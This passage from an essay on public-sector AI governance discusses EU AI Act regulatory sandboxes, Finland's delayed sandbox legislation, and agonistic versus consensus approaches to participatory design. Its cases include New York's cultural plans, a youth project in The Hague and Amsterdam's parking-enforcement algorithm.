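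Sandboxes are also expensive. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney report that a seven-month test of a delivery robot cost the applicant €100,000. A German scheme for regulatory innovation zones cost the authorities €60,000 to set up and €69,000 to run. The robot test alone cost well over the price cap for Helsinki's whole school AI trial, so a small municipality could hardly afford to take part by itself. The Act gives small and medium-sized companies privileged access, and Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney want public services to have the same, perhaps in partnership with such companies. Municipalities planning to use the same chatbot could also share one test, though each would still need to check the chatbot against its own services.

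*Testbed Europe*, a critique on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that the Act can be seen as a space for "perpetual experimentation", which makes it a less stable regulatory environment. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney do limit the sandbox to temporary tests, and the Act still applies there. The criticism applies more strongly to the MLOps half of their proposal, because a service that changes every week is hard for a claimant to understand or challenge.

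Participation could also become one more compliance step. An agency might hold its monthly workshops, file the minutes as evidence and change nothing. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney acknowledge critics who say that sandboxes merely repurpose "old technocratic tools". They answer that MLOps could let everyone from regulators to users take an active part throughout a system's life. This is not a very good answer, because a claimant who can watch the error rate has gained information but no power to change anything. A sandbox plan that required the agency to reply publicly to participants' objections before release would help more.

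A regulatory sandbox might suit officials who fear disclosure, because it lets them find mistakes without risking a fine or a public failure. But an agency could also use it to keep a planned service hidden from the public for longer, unless the regulator publishes what is being tested while the test is running.

### Finland's sandbox in late 2026

Finland does not appear to have opened its sandbox yet. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one by 2 August 2026. On 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published an amending regulation that postponed the deadline. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027 and says the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. If Finland waits until the deadline, an agency will have four months to test a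 new system before the rules apply, which is less time than the delivery robot needed.

High-risk systems that public authorities already use have longer to comply than new ones, until August 2030, according to the technology industry guide *EU:n tekoälyasetus* (Teknologiateollisuus, 2026).

Finland is passing its national legislation in two phases. The first, described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), produced a supervision act that took effect on 1 January 2026. MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026) reports that the act divides oversight among 15 regulators, coordinated by Traficom, the transport and communications agency. The second phase includes the sandbox, which Traficom would set up and run under a draft bill, the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta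 annetun lain muuttamiseksi*.

In December 2025 officials still planned to launch the sandbox on 2 August 2026. By February they had moved the presentation of the bill to late August, according to minutes from the economy ministry, TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (2026). Respondents to a consultation had asked for a clearer division of duties. Under the revised plan, the regulator for a given field could suspend a test and Traficom could end it. The data protection ombudsman would have a role from application to exit. The officials found it harder to define a role for authorities that protect fundamental rights, because the law did not yet specify which authorities those were. There is no public sign that the bill has reached Parliament, and Traficom's *AI regulatory sandboxes* offers a short definition but no way to apply.

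A benefits chatbot must already meet the Act's requirement, in force since 2 August 2026, to tell people when they are dealing with AI (Traficom, *More transparency now required when AI is used*, 2026). Finland is also preparing separate legislation to expand the use of AI in public advisory services. *Our Comments on Finland's Plans to Expand the Use of AI*, by researchers on the Trust-M migrant services project, recommends human oversight and consultation with stakeholders.

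Finnish discussion of the sandbox has mostly been about companies. *Lausunto* (2025), from the employers' federation EK, describes sandboxes as places where companies can safely test innovations. Slovenia has involved the public earlier, with its regulator, AKOS, letting individuals, companies and public bodies propose up to three subject areas for the national sandbox until 30 September 2026. A Slovenian who had trouble with a benefits system could therefore ask the regulator to start with benefits.

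## Where participation falls short

Claimants, caseworkers and officials can leave a co-design workshop still wanting different things. In *Ecologies of Contestation in Participatory Design* (2020), written before Sawhney led CAAI, he and Anh-Ton Tran argue that designers should openly recognise such conflicts and examine where they come from.

### Consensus or lasting disagreement

Sawhney and Tran draw on a dispute in democratic theory. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argues that a decision is legitimate if it comes from free deliberation among equals, in which everyone affected has the same chance to speak, question others and challenge the agenda. In such deliberation, participants give reasons that others could accept, and they aim for agreement.

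The political theorist Chantal Mouffe replies that no discussion is free of power and that some conflicts have no rational solution. Every consensus leaves someone out, and calling that consensus the reasonable view makes it harder for the person left out to object. Mouffe's alternative is agonism, in which opponents treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but still disagree about what these require.

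Suppose officials want a benefits system to flag possible fraud and claimants don't. A designer who follows Benhabib would look for a rule both could accept, perhaps a human check on every flag. A designer who follows Mouffe would make sure claimants could keep opposing the flags after launch. Both designers might well build the same human check, but the second would not treat it as settling the dispute.

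Agonism has become popular with design researchers. Sivakumar writes in *Agonistic Arrangements* that consensus-based models of environmental governance are limited in how they deal with power between social groups. In *Weaving Peace in a World of Conflict*, Maffei, Rugeles Joya and colleagues (2026) present participatory design as a way to turn hostility into agonism without trying to remove conflict. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) applied agonism to public-sector AI in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* and tried it out with 18 practitioners in five workshops.

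One objection is that an agency must eventually decide, and endless argument favours whoever can afford to keep arguing. Companies, for instance, were the most prominent respondents when the European Commission took feedback on its AI Act. Mouffe's defenders can answer that rich organisations have the same advantage in a search for consensus, where the advantage is harder to see. That is fair, but it doesn't help an official decide when to stop listening and start building.

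### New York's two cultural plans

Sawhney and Tran divide conflict in participatory design into four levels, which they call ecologies. One dispute they draw on concerned New York's arts policy. In 2015 the city passed a law requiring its Department of Cultural Affairs to write a cultural plan. NOCD-NY's *CreateNYC* describes many community workshops and eight focus groups, on subjects from public housing to organised labour. The department published the plan, also called CreateNYC, in July 2017. A coalition of artists, activists, community organisations and labour groups responded with a People's Cultural Plan.

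In Hyperallergic's *How NYC’s New Cultural Plan and the “People’s Plan” Can Work*, Kenneth Pietrobono compared the two plans. He was an artist on the city's advisory committee and had colleagues among the activists. His comparison fits the four ecologies well.

| Ecology | What designers examine | In New York |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural | The political, social and cultural setting | Decades of displacement and underfunding had left communities distrustful of the city |
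| Power | Relations between the people involved | The city had access to budgets and lawmakers; the activists could organise public pressure |
| Constructed | The materials and media that people use or make | A 175-page plan with 94 recommendations faced a 17-page list of demands |
| Value-based | What each side cares about and how that affects the work | City officials believed in gradual negotiation; the activists wanted radical equity |

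Conflicts often involve several levels at once. The activists objected to the city's lead contractor bringing in two firms that advised on real estate and planning. A spokesperson for the department told Hyperallergic, in *Artists and Activists Propose a "People’s Cultural Plan" for New York City*, that the firms understood planning and development in New York. People who blamed developers for pushing them out of their neighbourhoods objected to that very expertise. Better-run focus groups would not have removed this objection, because it was about whom the city had hired and what had happened before the first meeting.

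Pietrobono wanted New Yorkers to use both plans. The activists had clear demands, and the city had the means to meet some of them. He pointed out that the department had already agreed to require diversity reports and equity plans from the organisations it funds, one of the activists' core demands. In Hyperallergic's *How to Address the Shortcomings of New York City’s Official Cultural Plan*, the activists welcomed the city plan's attention to equity but called its narrative "cosmetic and feel-good".

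The case gives agonism some support, since the activists kept their own plan and the city still adopted part of it. But Pietrobono noted that most of their demands, including a citywide rent freeze, were outside the department's power. Public-sector AI has the same difficulty. Claimants who think their benefit is too low have a legitimate complaint, but the people who design the agency's chatbot cannot raise the benefit. The four ecologies can help a designer notice this kind of mismatch, but not decide which side is right.

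### A game for teenagers in The Hague

In *When Reality Kicks In* (2022), Klerks, Slingerland and colleagues were among the first to use the framework on another project. They had adapted a computer game, UpTrek, to help teenagers organise local events at a community centre in a poor neighbourhood of The Hague. A youth worker, whom they call Ammar, recruited eight teenagers aged 14 to 18. The project ran from September 2019 to September 2020 and was interrupted by the first Covid-19 lockdown. Ammar lost touch with most of the group and later recruited six others. The new recruits gradually lost interest, and the project ended early.

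Afterwards, the researchers sorted their notes, 94 emails and other records by ecology and by whether they came from before, during or after the lockdown. The most obvious change was in the socio-cultural setting. The teenagers' friendships and their trust in Ammar depended on meeting in person, and online meetings were no substitute. When the centre reopened, the designers joined workshops by video. They appeared on a giant screen above the teenagers, who had to walk up to the computer to speak to them.

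The analysis of power is more surprising. Ammar wanted the game and the designers wanted access to the teenagers, so each had something to offer the other. Both underestimated the teenagers, who could end the project by staying away. This power was real but crude, because leaving doesn't change the design. At the first workshop, one group had worked on a plan for longer opening hours at the centre, but the designers had arrived with a game.

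Klerks and colleagues add change over time to the framework. They and Ammar had expected life to return to normal after the lockdown, but the teenagers' priorities had changed. The researchers conclude that designers should keep checking whether everyone still wants the same things, for example by writing a project diary and discussing it together. They also warn that looking for conflict distracted them from what had gone well.

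The evidence for the designers' account of the teenagers is thin. They were analysing their own project, had made no recordings, and relied heavily on Ammar to explain what the teenagers thought. The pandemic also makes it impossible to know whether the project would otherwise have succeeded. The point about time is still convincing, because an agency that consults claimants once, two years before launch, may be designing for circumstances that no longer exist.

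### Whose rights are in dispute in cities

In *Contestations in urban mobility* (2022; *AI & Society*, 2023 issue), Sawhney applies the idea of contestation to AI in cities. He argues that efforts to democratise innovation often seek consensus while ignoring dissent, especially from marginalised groups. He examines the rights, risks and responsibilities of everyone involved to bring out those disagreements.

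The rights Sawhney describes start with the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", a claim to help shape a city as well as live in it. Sawhney extends it to free movement and to information about the data and algorithms behind transport services, and he includes residents who are not citizens. One of his examples comes from Washington, DC, where companies used algorithms to help decide where to place shared electric scooters. An analysis by the technology firm Coord found scooters in the densest and richest areas but none in the lower-income neighbourhoods east of the Anacostia River.

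Sawhney's main example of risk is parking control in Amsterdam. Cars with cameras drive around the city, covering more than 150,000 parking spaces, and software checks number plates against a national register. If it finds no permit or payment, a human inspector looks at the images and decides whether to visit the spot before anyone issues a fine. Sawhney worries about mistaken fines, about images that reveal more than a number plate, and about the cars' routes, which could expose some neighbourhoods to more fines than others.

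The city had published a description of the system in its algorithm register. According to the register, the city deletes data after 48 hours if the driver has paid and after 13 weeks if not, and drivers have six weeks to appeal online. Sawhney welcomes the openness but notes that 13 weeks of location data could be used for surveillance. The appeal process also covers only one of his three worries, because it lets drivers challenge fines but gives residents no way to object if they think the cars visit their street too often.

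Sawhney thinks Amsterdam remains responsible for the system even if a company supplies the software. The city classed the system as low-risk, while he thought the AI Act's proposed high-risk rules should apply. He is probably wrong about the law, since the Act lists specific high-risk uses and reading number plates for parking fines does not clearly match any of them. But the disagreement illustrates his argument well, because somebody has to decide how risky a system is, and in this case it was the city that wanted to use it.

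The article becomes more speculative towards the end. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, and Sawhney suggests that designers could treat a city's river as a participant too. Sensors might monitor its health, and software might raise tolls for boats when pollution rises. Engineers, Indigenous communities and environmental groups would oversee the system. However, a river cannot say what it wants, so the overseers would argue with one another about its interests.

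### What Sawhney and his colleagues concede

In 2018 and 2019 Sawhney helped run design workshops at The New School with Stae, a company that made city data easier to use. More than a dozen urban practitioners, data scientists and policy advocates took on roles such as safety advocate or job creator, then explored data on bike-sharing in Manhattan. Those without a background in data science struggled to find the data, understand the variables and write queries. Sawhney concludes that the tool suited experts and that engaging people in research and action is far harder than giving them visualisations. He still thinks the workshop helped participants question how the city used its data, though he gives no measure of this.

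These people worked on cities professionally, so most benefit claimants would probably find such data even harder. Better tools and more algorithmic literacy would help. Designers could also ask people about things they already know, such as whether there is ever a bike near their home when they need one.

Drobotowicz and other colleagues of Sawhney admit that their methods take months and that they have no answer to scarce resources. They also write that some people will always be left out. They suggest mapping everyone with a stake in a service and adding large surveys and usage logs to the workshops. They also cite the four ecologies and say researchers must stay critically engaged with conflict throughout a project. These measures make the work slower and more expensive, so trying to include more people worsens the shortage of time and money.

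Sawhney, Varanasi and Šerpytytė also acknowledged that joining a workshop takes some privilege. Harrington, Erete and Piper had gone further in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (2019), calling the design workshop "very much an affluent and privileged activity" and warning that collecting personal stories can do unintended harm.

This criticism applies to the co-design method, which begins by asking people for a story. Someone who has lost her housing benefit may not want to relive it for a researcher, especially if nothing changes afterwards. She does choose which story to tell, and the small trial exercises that follow let her leave early. Researchers could also ask for less. To improve a confusing letter, they need to know which sentence confused her but may not need to know what happened to her family.

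### Unpaid work and token consultation

The best-known outside criticism is *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues. They point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation, much of it unpaid or unnoticed, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Inviting the public to contribute more can therefore exploit them further. The critics also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to make a project look legitimate.

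Both criticisms could apply to the services Sawhney wants. A claimant who tests a chatbot for six months and reports its mistakes is doing quality control, and the officials who receive her reports are paid for their work. The simplest answer is to pay her and make sure the payment doesn't reduce her benefit. The teenagers in The Hague were offered a cinema ticket or free entry to a summer activity, and Ammar suspected that some of the second group came only for the reward. An agency may have the same problem, but if it pays nothing, it will mostly hear from people who can afford to work for free.

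A consultation can be tokenistic even when participants are paid. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They distinguish four degrees of participation: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the project. They found that participants rarely had the power to make decisions. Most projects asked for their views or preferences, and the designers decided what to do with the answers.

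The same criticism applies to much of the Finnish work. The Helsinki school project involved the people affected late, and the agency and the regulator settle the sandbox plan between themselves. Migrants in Espoo did help design postcards, but this gave them a say in something minor.

Participants arguably shouldn't always make the final decision, because they don't answer to voters. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) describes participatory AI as facing higher standards in the public sector than in the private sector. One reason may be that a government has to be fair to people who didn't take part. But participation without any power is hard to tell from market research, so an agency could at least give participants some specific powers, such as a vote on the shared indicators or the right to delay a launch.

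### Depth and reach

Workshops also involve few people. Three workshops held in 2025 on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had 8, 6 and 43 participants. A group of six has time to find out why its members disagree, but it is too small to represent public opinion.

Sitra's online discussion that autumn was far larger than the workshops, with nearly 6,500 participants, but that was still only about one in 900 Finns. They chose to take part, so people with strong views on AI were probably over-represented, and people who avoid digital services were probably missing.

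The discussion had less depth because of this reach. The participants wanted humans to remain in control, but that could mean a caseworker who decides every claim or one who checks a sample once a month. The difference greatly affects claimants and the agency's budget. A shared wish for human control could therefore hide the sort of conflict that Sawhney and Tran want designers to examine.

An agency could use the two together, first holding a large discussion to see which questions divide people, then having small groups from each side work through a real case. It would also have to look for people who took part in neither. It would find some of them through the surveys and usage logs that Drobotowicz and colleagues recommend, but logs only record people who already use a service. In Washington, logs would have shown little demand for scooters east of the Anacostia because there were none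 there to rent.
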